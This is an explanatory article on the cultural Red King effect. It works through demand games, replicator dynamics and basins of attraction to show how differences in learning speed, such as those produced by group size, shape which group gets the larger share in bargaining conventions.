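# The Cultural Red King Effect: How Learning Speed and Group Size Shape Conventions

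## Conventions, conflicts of interest and learning populations

The cultural Red King effect is a result in evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that models how patterns of behaviour spread through populations. It concerns two groups whose members meet repeatedly to divide a resource, say 10 units, and who get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Over time the groups settle into a habitual split, such as 5 units each, or 6 for one group and 4 for the other. The effect is that the group with lower reactivity, meaning the one that changes its behaviour less readily in response to the other, becomes more likely to get the 6 units.

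Group size alone can produce the difference in reactivity. In *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, published in Nautilus, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor gives the example of a business or academic discipline that is 10 per cent women and 90 per cent men. If people there meet at random, both women and men deal mostly with men, so men's behaviour affects women's results far more than women's behaviour affects men's. The women therefore adapt sooner, and in many of the models they adapt by asking for less. The models don't assume that women are worse bargainers or that anyone is prejudiced. In some other games, the more reactive group becomes more likely to get what it wants, which is called the cultural Red Queen effect.

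The idea came from biology. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, studied mutualisms, relationships between two species that benefit both, and found that the slowly evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name inverts the older term "Red Queen effect", which the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) explains as a species having to evolve quickly just to keep up, as a predator must with its prey, and traces to the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

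Justin Bruner developed the cultural version of the effect in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (2017), which applies it to social groups instead of species. His model derives the difference in speed from the relative size of the groups, whereas Bergstrom and Lachmann had set the two speeds by hand. Bruner dates the underlying observation to his 2014 doctoral dissertation. O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017) credits him with the observation and generalises it. Bruner had used equations for infinitely large populations, and O'Connor also found the effect in simulations of small populations whose members remember their past encounters and act on them.

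### Best responses, equilibria and conventions

In game theory, a game specifies the actions available to each player and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium when each player's action is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing actions alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds a stronger notion, the strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone ends up worse off.

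Driving on the right is a standard example of a convention. Everyone could just as well drive on the left, but a person who tries it alone risks a crash. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on such cases. He described a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, and *Convention for One* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view in philosophy. His full definition requires more than an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), people must also have roughly the same preferences over possible combinations of actions, each must prefer that the others conform, and all of this must be common knowledge.

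Those conditions fit bargaining badly, because the two sides of a 6–4 split want different things. Many later writers in Lewis's tradition therefore also study conventions under a partial conflict of interest. Work on the Red King effect follows them and uses "convention" broadly to mean a pattern of behaviour in a population that nobody gains by abandoning while the others keep to it. Such a pattern can be unfair, and it can exist without anyone having agreed to it.

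### The demand game

Most of this research models bargaining with the Nash demand game. Two players each demand a share of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than the resource, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor 2022) lists trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the division of housework among the game's applications. Bruner uses a version with a resource of 10 and three possible demands: Low (4), Medium (5) and High (6). Each cell in the table gives the row player's payoff first.

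| | Low (4) | Medium (5) | High (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (4)** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | **4, 6** |
| **Medium (5)** | 5, 4 | **5, 5** | 0, 0 |
| **High (6)** | **6, 4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The bold cells are the three pure equilibria, meaning that each player makes one definite demand rather than randomising. At the equal split, a player who switches to demanding 4 gets 4 instead of 5, and one who switches to 6 pushes the total to 11 and gets nothing. At the 6–4 split, the player demanding 6 gets less by asking for less. The player demanding 4 gets nothing by asking for more, since even a demand of 5 brings the total to 11. The 4–6 split is the same with the roles reversed. All three equilibria are strict because a player who changes their demand alone always gets less.

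No other cell has this property. If the demands add up to less than 10, at least one player could have asked for more and received it, and if they add up to more than 10, at least one could have dropped to 4 and received something. The same reasoning applies when the resource can be divided more finely. Any pair of demands that exactly uses it up is an equilibrium, so if players can demand any amount, there are infinitely many equilibria, including 50–50 and 90–10 splits, and rationality alone doesn't determine which one the players reach.

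An unequal split can become a convention only if people can tell who is supposed to get the larger part. In a single population without visible groups, either everyone comes to demand 5, or the population settles into a mixture of people who demand 4 and people who demand 6. With the payoffs above, two thirds of the mixture demand 4 and one third demand 6. A person demanding 6 then succeeds two times in three and averages 4, the same as a person demanding 4. The mixture is stable, but each meeting wastes a fifth of the resource on average. Two people who demand 4 leave 2 units unclaimed, and two who demand 6 lose all 10.

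When everyone has a visible label, Blue or Green, and can adjust their demands to the label of the person they meet, the wasteful mixture is no longer stable between the groups. If Blues demand 6 slightly more often than Greens do, demanding 6 works better for a Blue than for a Green. More Blues then demand 6, and the gap widens until all Blues demand 6 from Greens and all Greens demand 4 from Blues. The labels remove the waste but also make it possible for one group to get less in every meeting with the other.

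### Two senses of an inferior convention

A convention can be bad in two ways. The stag hunt, a game based on an example of Rousseau's, illustrates one of them. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag requires both hunters and feeds them well, while either hunter can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | **2, 2** | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | **1, 1** |

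If everyone hunts hare, each hunter earns 1, and anyone who goes after a stag alone earns nothing. The habit holds although every single person would be better off if all of them hunted stag. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes players in this position as "stuck" at the worse of two equilibria. Such a convention is inferior for all. (The philosopher Seumas Miller has turned the example against Lewis: a hare hunter does not care what the other person hunts, so hare hunting fails Lewis's definition. In the wide sense of the word it is a convention.)

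The 6–4 split in the demand game is bad in another way, because it is worse than the equal split for only one group. Both splits distribute all 10 units, so moving from 6–4 to 5–5 would give one group a unit by taking it from the other, and no arrangement would be preferred by both. The Red King effect in this game concerns which group gets the smaller share. It gives no reason to expect that learning will leave everyone stuck in an outcome they all dislike.

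Hare hunters who could all meet and trust one another would agree to switch to hunting stag, because each would gain. If the group with 6 met the group with 4, self-interest would not lead them to a similar agreement. Both kinds of convention can last a long time, but partly for different reasons, so what dislodges one may not dislodge the other.

The demand game is not the only game in which two sides want different equilibria. The simplest is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. Bruner's version has a coffeehouse and a teahouse:

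| | Coffeehouse | Teahouse |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffeehouse** | **2, 1** | 0, 0 |
| **Teahouse** | 0, 0 | **1, 2** |

Each bold cell is an equilibrium, since a person who goes to the other place alone meets nobody. The row player prefers the first equilibrium and the column player prefers the second. Unlike the demand game, this game has no pure equilibrium with an even split, so if the players always meet at one place, one of them gets less than the other. They could each randomise, going to their own favourite place two times in three. This is also an equilibrium and gives both the same average payoff, but they would miss each other so often that the average would be only 2/3, less than even the disadvantaged player gets at a fixed meeting place. If they instead chose the place by a coin toss that both could see, each would average 1.5.

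The demand game also has a safe choice, since a demand of 4 brings in 4 whatever the other player asks for, while neither choice in the battle of the sexes guarantees anything. Against a partner who picks at random, a player does best by making the modest demand in the demand game and by choosing their own favourite place in the battle of the sexes. Bruner finds that a small group tends to lose in the demand game and win in the battle of the sexes. He explains both results by the minority's quick response to a majority that has not yet settled on anything.

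### How a population learns

An equilibrium analysis lists the possible conventions without saying which of them a population will reach. For that one needs a rule of change, and the commonest in this literature is the replicator dynamics. Under this rule, strategies that earn more than their group's average spread, and strategies that earn less shrink. In the step-by-step form that Bruner uses, the equation for one group is

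xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) × Fᵢ / F

where xᵢ(t) is the share of the group using strategy i at time t, Fᵢ is the average payoff of that strategy, and F is the average payoff in the group as a whole. A strategy that earns 10 per cent more than the average grows by 10 per cent. O'Connor gives the continuous form, in which the rate of change of a strategy's share equals the share multiplied by the difference between the strategy's payoff and the group's average.

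Suppose Blues and Greens bargain only with each other, and in both groups a third of the members demand 4, a third demand 5 and a third demand 6. A Blue who demands 4 always gets it. A Blue who demands 5 succeeds against two thirds of the Greens and averages 3.33. A Blue who demands 6 succeeds against one third and averages 2. The average over all Blues is 3.11. Each demand's new share among Blues is its old share multiplied by its payoff and divided by this average.

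| Demand | Share before | Average payoff | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 4.00 | 42.9% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.33 | 35.7% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 2.00 | 21.4% |

The Greens change in the same way. A demand of 5 is safer now that fewer people demand 6, and after the second update it earns 4.25 and overtakes the demand of 4. From this starting point, both groups end up at the equal split.

If the Blues still start evenly mixed but 60 per cent of the Greens demand 6, with 20 per cent making each of the other demands, both groups do badly at first and begin to demand less. After three updates, the share of Greens demanding 6 has fallen to 39 per cent, but 76 per cent of the Blues now demand 4, which makes demanding 6 worthwhile for the Greens again. More Greens then return to that demand, and the groups settle at 6 for the Greens and 4 for the Blues. If the Greens instead update three times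 for each Blue update, they abandon their high demands before enough Blues have lowered theirs to make demanding 6 worthwhile. The groups then settle on the equal split, so in this case the Greens do better by learning more slowly.

The equation comes from biology, where payoffs stand for offspring. Applied to people, it usually describes imitation, in which they copy whatever is working for others. Bruner notes that it also fits some models of individuals who learn from their own rewards. O'Connor points out that, for social groups, the imitation reading assumes that Blues copy only Blues and Greens copy only Greens. She considers this assumption well supported in some domains, such as how children learn behaviour thought proper to their gender, and less so in others.

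### What "more likely" means

The replicator dynamics is deterministic, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population reaches that convention. The even mixture in the first example lies in the basin of the 5–5 convention. The second starting point lies in the basin of the 6–4 convention that favours the Greens, as long as the two groups learn at the same speed.

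Researchers usually measure the basins numerically. Bruner draws starting populations at random, runs the equation until each one settles, and counts how many reach each convention. With two groups of equal size, nearly 60 per cent of the runs reach the equal split, and the rest divide evenly between the two unequal conventions, so each group has about a one-in-five chance of gaining the advantage. A difference in reactivity leaves the payoff table and its three pure equilibria unchanged but moves the boundaries between the basins, so some starting points that used to lead to one convention now lead to another. Calling the convention that favours the slower group "more likely" means that its basin takes up a larger share of the possible starting points. In O'Connor's simulations, where chance also decides who meets whom, the corresponding measure is the share of runs that end at each convention.

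Neither number can be used to forecast the outcome for an actual pair of groups. Bruner's count treats every initial mixture of strategies as equally probable, but people who begin to deal with each other bring expectations from elsewhere, so they rarely start from a random mixture. If one group already expects to get more, the two may start deep inside the basin of attraction of the convention that favours it.

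## Why the slower-evolving species can win

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973. As *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises it, species must keep evolving to survive against enemies that are evolving too, yet their fitness stays the same on average. According to *Should we hail the Red King?* (2022), Van Valen first meant the hypothesis to explain recurring patterns of extinction in the fossil record and later extended it to competition between species more generally.

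Evolving faster helps a species against its enemies. When hosts develop immunity to a parasite, parasites that can evade it begin to spread, followed by hosts with a new defence. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) model this as a game in which one side's success is always the other's failure. They find that the faster side does better, because no combination of strategies is stable and both sides must keep evolving. A mutualism, by contrast, has stable arrangements at which evolution can stop. Speed matters only before the two species reach one, while it can still affect which one they reach.

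### Bergstrom and Lachmann's model

Bergstrom and Lachmann studied a game with two such arrangements. Individuals of population 1 meet individuals of population 2 at random, and each has one of two strategies, called "insist" and "yield" here. The table gives population 1's payoff first, and k is at least 0 and less than 2.

| | Population 2 yields | Population 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1 insists** | **2, 1** | 0, 0 |
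| **Population 1 yields** | k, k | **1, 2** |

The bold cells are the two pure equilibria. Population 1 does better at the first and population 2 at the second. The names only label behaviour, and the model doesn't require a caterpillar or a fungus to decide anything.

Each individual gets k when both yield. With k = 0, this is the coffeehouse and teahouse game again, since two people who each go to the other's favourite place don't meet. With k = 1, as O'Connor notes, it is a small demand game, in which each side can ask for 1 or 2 units out of 3. For k = 1.5, Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, use the example of two drivers stuck in a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 2 to each driver, and the effort of clearing the road subtracts 1. A driver who shovels alone nets 1, while the other gets 2. If both shovel, they share the effort and net 1.5 each.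 If neither does, both stay stuck and get nothing.

Let x be the share of population 1 that insists and y the share of population 2 that insists. A member of population 1 who insists earns 2 from every partner who yields and nothing from the rest, which averages 2(1 − y). One who yields averages k(1 − y) + y. Both populations follow the replicator dynamics, each with its own speed:

dx/dt = m x [2(1 − y) − F₁]

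dy/dt = n y [2(1 − x) − F₂]

Here F₁ and F₂ are the average payoffs in the two populations, and m and n are the rate multipliers. If n is three times m, population 2 responds three times as strongly to the same difference in payoff. Veller and colleagues complain that m and n have no clear biological interpretation. A species may evolve faster because its generations are shorter or its mutations more frequent, and also because it is more numerous or under stronger selection, and these causes need not all have the same effect. (In finite populations, they find, some of the model's results even reverse in the long run.)

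In population 1, insisting earns more than yielding by

2(1 − y) − k(1 − y) − y = (2 − k) − (3 − k)y

This difference is zero when y = (2 − k)/(3 − k). The game is symmetric, so the same calculation for population 2 gives the same value for x. The interior rest point, where both strategies earn the same in both populations and nothing changes, therefore lies at

x* = y* = (2 − k)/(3 − k)

With k = 1.5, x* is one third. Drivers in one population get a higher payoff from staying in the car as long as fewer than a third of the drivers in the other population do the same. Above a third, shovelling gives them the higher payoff.

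The rest point is unstable. If slightly more than x* of population 1 insists, yielding becomes the better strategy in population 2, and as more of population 2 yields, insisting becomes even more advantageous in population 1. This continues until everyone in population 1 insists and everyone in population 2 yields. A small change in the other direction leads to the opposite arrangement. Neither m nor n appears in the formula for x*, so a difference in speed cannot move the rest point.

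### How speed moves the boundary

All possible starting points form a square, with x along the bottom and y up the side. At equal speeds, a straight diagonal through the rest point divides the two basins of attraction, and the population that starts with more insisters gets the arrangement it prefers. O'Connor plots the case where k = 1.5 and one population evolves three times as fast as the other. The line still passes through the rest point, but it now curves, and the slower population's preferred arrangement has the larger basin.

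The curve comes from two regions of the square. In the upper right, more than x* of each population insists, so insisting does badly and becomes rarer in both. Once one population falls below x*, insisting becomes the better choice for the other, which then stops giving way. The faster population falls below x* first and ends up with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

In the lower left, the share of each population that insists is below x*, so insisting does well and spreads in both. The population that first passes x* makes yielding the better choice for the other, so the faster population wins. In the two remaining corners, one population is above x* and the other is below it, so both are already moving towards the same arrangement and speed makes no difference.

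Suppose k = 1.5, and 70 per cent of population 1 and 80 per cent of population 2 insist at the start. At equal speeds, the share of population 1 that insists falls to one third while about 66 per cent of population 2 still insists, and population 2 gets its preferred arrangement. If population 2 is three times as fast, its share falls to one third while about 57 per cent of population 1 still insists. Population 1 then gets the better deal, although a smaller share of its members insisted at the start.

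Now suppose 15 per cent of population 1 and 10 per cent of population 2 insist. If both evolve at the same speed, population 1 wins because it started ahead. If population 2 evolves three times as fast, more than a third of its members insist by the time only about a fifth of population 1 does, and population 2 wins.

Which population gains overall depends on the area of each region. The upper-right region has area (1 − x*)² and the lower-left one x*². Gokhale and Traulsen explain the Red King effect by comparing these areas. With k = 1.5, slowness helps in four ninths of the square, and speed helps in only one ninth.

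The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when population 2 is so fast that it settles on its best response before population 1 changes. If x starts above x*, all of population 2 soon yields. Insisting then earns 2 in population 1 and yielding earns k, so population 1 slowly moves to insisting. If x starts below x*, all of population 2 soon insists, and population 1 slowly moves to yielding because insisting earns nothing. The initial value of y doesn't affect the outcome in this case. The slow population gets its preferred arrangement whenever x starts above x*, so the basin of that arrangement takes up 1 − x* = 1/(3 − k) of the square.

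| k | Rest point x* | Basin of the slow population's preferred arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The slower population's preferred arrangement has the larger basin of attraction when k is above 1, and the faster population's does when k is below 1. At k = 0.5, the faster population gets its preferred arrangement from 60 per cent of starting points.

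The table shows the largest effect that a difference in speed can have in each case. More moderate differences have smaller effects, and these too can be calculated. Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating gives the boundary between the basins as the curve through the rest point on which

n[H(x) − H(x*)] = m[H(y) − H(x*)], where H(z) = x* ln z + (1 − x*) ln(1 − z)

With k = 1.5, the slow population's basin covers 50 per cent of the square when the two speeds are equal, about 56 per cent when the other population is three times as fast, and about 60 per cent when it is eight times as fast. The basin can never exceed two thirds of the square.

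The slower species has the advantage only for some values of k. The Red King effect appears when two partners who both yield each earn more than someone who yields alone, as two drivers who both shovel do. When k is below 1, the faster species has the larger basin in this model. Veller and colleagues regard only these games as true mutualisms, because only in them do both populations prefer either of the two arrangements to a failure to coordinate.

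### The steering wheel

O'Connor explains the effect with an analogy from the economist Thomas Schelling. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but both would rather lose face than crash. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that this car can no longer turn, and swerves. A slowly evolving species likewise cannot change course quickly, so the faster one adapts to it. In a 2003 book chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann also describe the effect in terms of bargaining, writing that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", so that it can commit to threats.

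The analogy shows why an inability to adapt can be an advantage, but the driver commits on purpose, and the opponent swerves because they foresee the crash. Nobody in the evolutionary model does either. The faster population moves towards yielding because yielding has the higher payoff at the moment, even if insisting would have had a higher payoff later.

In the University of Washington's announcement, Bergstrom gives an example in which neither species needs foresight. Some ants protect the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies from parasites, and the caterpillars produce a sugary, protein-rich food for them. When caterpillars offer little, some ants may evolve to look for food elsewhere, which favours caterpillars that offer more. If the ants evolve to accept less, the caterpillars are no longer under pressure to offer more. How fast a species evolves determines how long it keeps up this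 kind of pressure before it gives way.

A second difference is that a driver who throws away the steering wheel is committed to going straight, while a slow population keeps doing whatever it did at the start, which may be yielding. If only 10 per cent of a slow population insists at first, the other 90 per cent will be slow to stop yielding, and a fast population will take advantage of them.

For the same reason, the analogy gives the wrong answer when k is below 1. With k = 0.5, a single player who could visibly commit to insisting would still win, because the partner would get 1 by yielding and nothing by insisting. Yet the slow population gets its preferred arrangement from only 40 per cent of starting points. Chicken has the payoff structure of the games with k between 1 and 2, since a driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too. The analogy comes from the range in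 which the Red King effect holds, so it can't explain why the effect reverses outside that range.

### Partners who adapt to one host

The model assumes that everyone meets everyone, so a fast population responds to the average behaviour of the slow one, and a single slow individual has no influence on how its partners behave. But many real hosts carry their own symbionts, the organisms that live in or on them. Damore and Gore (2011), in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, modelled a slowly evolving host species in which each host interacts only with its own subpopulation of symbionts. They found that when the symbionts evolve much faster, the populations end up as they would in a sequential game in which the host moves first and its symbionts respond.

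In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, suppose that k = 0.5 and only 5 per cent of the hosts insist. Under random mixing, the fast symbionts mostly meet hosts that yield, so they evolve to insist, and the few insisting hosts earn nothing. If each host has its own symbionts, an insisting host's symbionts evolve to yield and the host earns 2, while a yielding host's symbionts evolve to insist and the host earns 1. Insisting hosts then leave more offspring, so insisting can spread even if very few hosts insist at first. This happens for every value of k in the model, including those for which random mixing favours the faster species.

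Bergstrom and Lachmann found that population structure, meaning any departure from random mixing, magnifies the advantage of the slower species. The calculation for separate symbionts shows one way this can happen. The steering wheel analogy also fits better here, because each host's behaviour is fixed and its partners adapt to it, though still without anyone intending it.

Damore and Gore find that moving first is a handicap for the host if the symbionts are parasites. A host with a particular defence gives its fast-evolving parasites a fixed target, and they adapt to it before the host species can change. The Red Queen's conclusion therefore still holds between enemies.

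### Larger groups and unequal rewards

Several ants usually tend each caterpillar, and many wasps visit a fig tree, so Gokhale and Traulsen extended the snowdrift game to larger groups. In their 20-player version, each individual meets 19 members of the other species. One volunteer is enough to produce the full benefit for everybody, and multiple volunteers share the cost. With two players, the game is identical to Bergstrom and Lachmann's with k = 1.5.

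With 20 players, x* rises from 0.33 to 0.937, so only 6.3 per cent of each species volunteers at the interior rest point. The rest point moves because an individual with so many partners can usually do nothing and rely on someone else. From nearly every starting point, doing nothing is therefore the better strategy at first, so it spreads in both species and becomes common first in the faster one. When one species evolved eight times as fast as the other, Gokhale and Traulsen found that most starting points led to the faster species' preferred outcome. The same difference in speed had favoured the slower species in the two-player game. If the faster species were infinitely fast, the slower one would get its preferred outcome from only 6.3 per cent of starting points.

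A much smaller change can also reverse the result. Gokhale and Traulsen considered a case in which each member of the fast species meets two members of the slow species at once, while each member of the slow species still meets one partner. The fast species then switches to volunteering only when fewer than 44 per cent of the slow species volunteer, instead of 67 per cent. In the limiting case of extreme speed, the slow species' basin also shrinks from 67 to 44 per cent of the square, turning its advantage into a disadvantage.

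In that limit, only the fast species' choice between its two strategies matters, because it has settled before the slow species moves. The outcome therefore depends on how many slow partners each fast individual has. A wasp, for example, deals with only one fig, although each fig deals with many wasps. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, ran simulations with an eightfold difference in speed and found a matching pattern. The slower species had the larger basin when each fast-evolving individual dealt with one slow partner, and the faster species did when each dealt with four. They suggest that a slowly evolving host can therefore dominate symbionts that each have one host, but that symbionts may have the advantage in many-to-many relationships, such as those between plants and root fungi, where one fungus can connect several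 plants.

Gao and colleagues also added a reward for cooperation that depends on how many individuals cooperate. In the 20-player game without the reward, the faster species does better, as Gokhale and Traulsen had found. The reward makes it worthwhile to contribute even when many others already do, so the share of contributors at the rest point rises. Once the reward is large enough to push that share above one half, the slower species does better. In the two-player game, the share is already above one half, and no reward of this kind reverses the effect.

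If the two species receive different rewards, the advantage can shift in either direction. Differences in reward or number of participants can also divide the benefits unequally when both species evolve at the same speed. In simulations of this case, the species with fewer participants gained more. So did the species with the smaller reward, because it had less reason to contribute and more often left the work to the other. A biologist who finds that the slower-evolving partner in a mutualism benefits more therefore can't conclude that its slowness is the cause.

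The natural examples don't test the model, because it can favor either the slower-evolving or the faster-evolving species. Gao and colleagues mention lichens as a mutualism in which the slower-evolving partner is dominant. For the opposite case, they point to grasses and the fungi living inside them, where the faster-evolving fungi appear to reduce their hosts' sexual reproduction. They suggest that differences in payoffs, rewards and numbers of partners might explain why the outcomes differ. That may be right, but a test would have to measure the payoffs first and then check whether the species predicted to have the advantage does.

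Bergstrom said in 2002 that it would take much more work to learn how far the effect shapes real mutualisms, and that he did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution. His expectation is consistent with the model, because individuals with the currently better strategy leave more offspring, whatever happens to the species later. The benefit of slow change comes only later, and it goes to the whole population, including the descendants of those that changed first.

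## How being in a minority speeds up learning

In Bruner's model, two groups learn at different speeds because they differ in how much each affects the other's payoffs. Two groups of people in the same workplace have no built-in difference in learning speed, unlike two species with different generation times.

### Strategies that depend on the partner's group

In an example population that is 90 per cent Blue and 10 per cent Green, pairs form at random, so people bargain with both their own group and the other. Everyone can see which group a partner belongs to, and nobody can change groups. Each person may demand one amount from Blues and another from Greens, so a strategy is a pair of demands. For example, a Blue might demand 5 from Blues and 6 from Greens. With three possible demands for each group, there are nine strategies.

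Strategies spread within each group by the replicator equation. What counts as success is the average payoff over all of a person's meetings. If s is the Greens' share of the population, then

payoff to a Green = (1 − s) × average against Blues + s × average against Greens

payoff to a Blue = s × average against Greens + (1 − s) × average against Blues

When s = 0.1, meetings with Blues have a weight of 90 per cent in a Green's payoff, while meetings with Greens have a weight of 10 per cent in a Blue's. Suppose that changing one's demand towards the other group would bring in one more unit per meeting with that group. A Green who makes the change gains 0.9 units on average, and a Blue gains 0.1. Under the replicator equation, strategies spread in proportion to their advantage, so the same improvement spreads roughly nine times as fast among Greens as among Blues.

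The difference appears after a single update. Suppose that in both groups a third of the members make each demand when they meet the other group, and everyone gets 5 when they meet their own group.

| Demand towards the other group | Payoff to a Green | Share of Greens after one update | Payoff to a Blue | Share of Blues after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.10 | 41.4% | 4.90 | 33.9% |
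| 5 | 3.50 | 35.4% | 4.83 | 33.5% |
| 6 | 2.30 | 23.2% | 4.70 | 32.6% |

Both groups have the same reason to lower their demands, but the share demanding 6 falls by ten percentage points among Greens and by less than one among Blues. Asking Greens for too much barely lowers a Blue's overall payoff, because nine tenths of a Blue's meetings are with other Blues.

After three updates, 55 per cent of the Greens demand 4 from Blues, while 31 per cent of the Blues still demand 6 from Greens. The share of Blues demanding 6 never drops below about 30 per cent. Once enough Greens demand 4, demanding 6 becomes a Blue's best choice, and the Blues switch to it. When the groups are equal in size, the same starting mixture leads to the equal split, because demanding 5 becomes safe before either group has settled on 4.

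Everyone learns fastest about the people they meet most, and both groups meet Blues most often. Greens and Blues therefore both adjust quickly to Blues and slowly to Greens, so Greens aren't better learners in general.

### How often the minority loses

Bruner repeated his simulations of the 4–5–6 game with ever smaller minorities. The table compares a 1 per cent minority with groups of equal size. (The figure for the equal split in the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

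| Convention between the groups | Equal groups | Minority of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Nearly 60% | About 31% |
| Minority gets 4, majority gets 6 | About 20% | About 62% |
| Minority gets 6, majority gets 4 | About 20% | Under 7% |

The minority becomes three times as likely to end up with the smaller share. Most of this increase comes from runs that would otherwise have reached the equal split, and the rest from runs that would have favoured the minority.

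A minority's small size makes the outcome more likely and also worse for each of its members. In the population with 10 per cent Greens, suppose that two people from the same group always split equally. If Greens get 4 from Blues, a Green averages 4.1 units per meeting and a Blue averages 5.1. If Greens and Blues also split equally, both would average 5, so each Green would gain 0.9 units per meeting and each Blue would lose only 0.1.

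Members of the same group usually treat each other equally in these models. *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage* (O'Connor, Bright and Bruner, 2018) uses the same framework and reports that the most common outcome within a group is for everyone to learn to demand 5. Sometimes a group instead gets stuck in the wasteful mixture of people who demand 4 and people who demand 6.

Group size affects the outcome only through speed, so a speed difference with another cause should have a similar effect. O'Connor tested this in the 4–5–6 game with two populations whose members interact only with the other population. She let one population update up to ten times as often as the other and ran 10,000 simulations. The slower population again became more likely to get 6 and less likely to get 4.

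### Where the 62 per cent comes from

A short calculation, which is not in Bruner's paper, comes close to his numbers. As in the limiting case for two species, suppose that the minority settles completely on its best response before the majority changes at all. The outcome then depends only on what the majority happens to demand from the minority at the start. Let l, m and h be the shares of the majority that demand 4, 5 and 6. A member of the minority can expect

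- 4 units from demanding 4, whatever the majority does
- 5(1 − h) units from demanding 5, which fails only against a demand of 6
- 6l units from demanding 6, which succeeds only against a demand of 4

For the minority, demanding 4 is better than demanding 5 if more than a fifth of the majority demands 6 (h > 0.2), and better than demanding 6 if less than two thirds of the majority demands 4 (l < 2/3). When both conditions hold, the minority settles for 4, and the majority then slowly learns to demand 6. If the minority's best response is 5, the groups end up at the equal split. If it is 6, the majority eventually settles for 4.

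*Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) describes Bruner's procedure as 2,000 runs with starting moves drawn from the whole range of possible mixtures. To estimate how often each case occurs, suppose that every mixture of the three demands is equally likely in the majority. The mixtures form a triangle, and the probability of each case is its share of the area. More than a fifth of the majority demands 6 in 0.8² = 0.64 of all mixtures. In these mixtures 4 is the best response, unless more than two thirds of the majority demands 4. Those exceptions make up (1 − 0.2 − 0.667)², or about 0.02, of all mixtures, so 4 is the best response with probability 0.62. The same method gives 0.30 for a demand of 5 and 0.08 for a demand of 6.

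Bruner's simulations with a 1 per cent minority gave about 62 per cent, about 31 per cent and under 7 per cent. The calculation agrees with these figures better than one might expect, since it ignores the small changes that even a 99 per cent majority undergoes while the minority adapts. It also ignores that a majority member's strategy pairs a demand towards the minority with one towards the majority, so the first can spread merely because the second succeeds. Still, the calculation indicates that 62 per cent is about the largest effect group size can have in this game under these assumptions. O'Connor likewise notes that the effect has an upper limit under the replicator dynamics.

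The minority gives in because, in most randomly chosen mixtures, more than a fifth of the majority demands 6. If almost everyone in the majority demanded 5 from everyone, a tiny minority would quickly learn to demand 5 as well, and its speed would help establish the equal split.

### When the low demand is too low

The same calculation works for other Low and High demands that add up to 10. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, or 2, 5 and 8, the minority's best responses change considerably.

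| Low, Medium, High | Minority settles for Low | Both settle on Medium | Minority gets High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 3, 5, 7 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 14% | 52% | 34% |

In the 2–5–8 game, the minority is more than twice as likely to get the larger share as the smaller one, which is a cultural Red Queen effect. Demanding 2 guarantees only 2 units, so the minority does it only if more than 60 per cent of the majority demands 8 and less than a quarter demands 2. Against an evenly mixed majority, demanding 2 brings in 2 units, while demanding 5 brings in 3.33 on average and demanding 8 brings in 2.67.

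In this limiting case, the advantage passes from the majority to the minority when Low falls below about 2.7. O'Connor reports a similar threshold for populations that learn at different speeds, where the faster one has the advantage if Low is below 3. She gives much the same reason. Demanding Low is always less risky, but when Low is worth little, the fast learners do better on average at the start by demanding High.

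The reversal only partly mirrors the original effect. In the 4–5–6 game, a tiny minority usually ends up with less, whereas in the 2–5–8 game the equal split is the most likely outcome even for a tiny minority. But an unequal convention does far more harm in the 2–5–8 game, because the disadvantaged group gets 2 instead of 4.

In their review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead (2020) object on these grounds to treating the effect as an explanation that needs only minimal conditions. They point out that a difference in group size produces inequality only with certain learning rules, games and payoffs, and that bargaining games with slightly different payoffs can favour minorities. The table supports their point. To tell which group has the advantage in a real case, one would have to know what the modest demand is worth compared with the ambitious one, as well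 as which group is smaller.

### More contact within each group

In most societies, people spend more time with others like themselves than they would if they met at random, which might protect a minority. Bruner tested this idea by adding a parameter e, which runs from 0 for random meetings to 1 for complete separation. A person's chance of meeting someone from the other group is then (1 − e) times that group's share of the population.

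The probability of each convention stayed about the same at every level of e he tried. In his example, the minority makes up 20 per cent of the population. When meetings are random, minority members meet the majority 80 per cent of the time, and majority members meet the minority 20 per cent of the time. With e = 0.2, these figures fall to 64 and 16 per cent. Both groups learn about each other more slowly, but minority members still meet the other group four times as often as majority members do.

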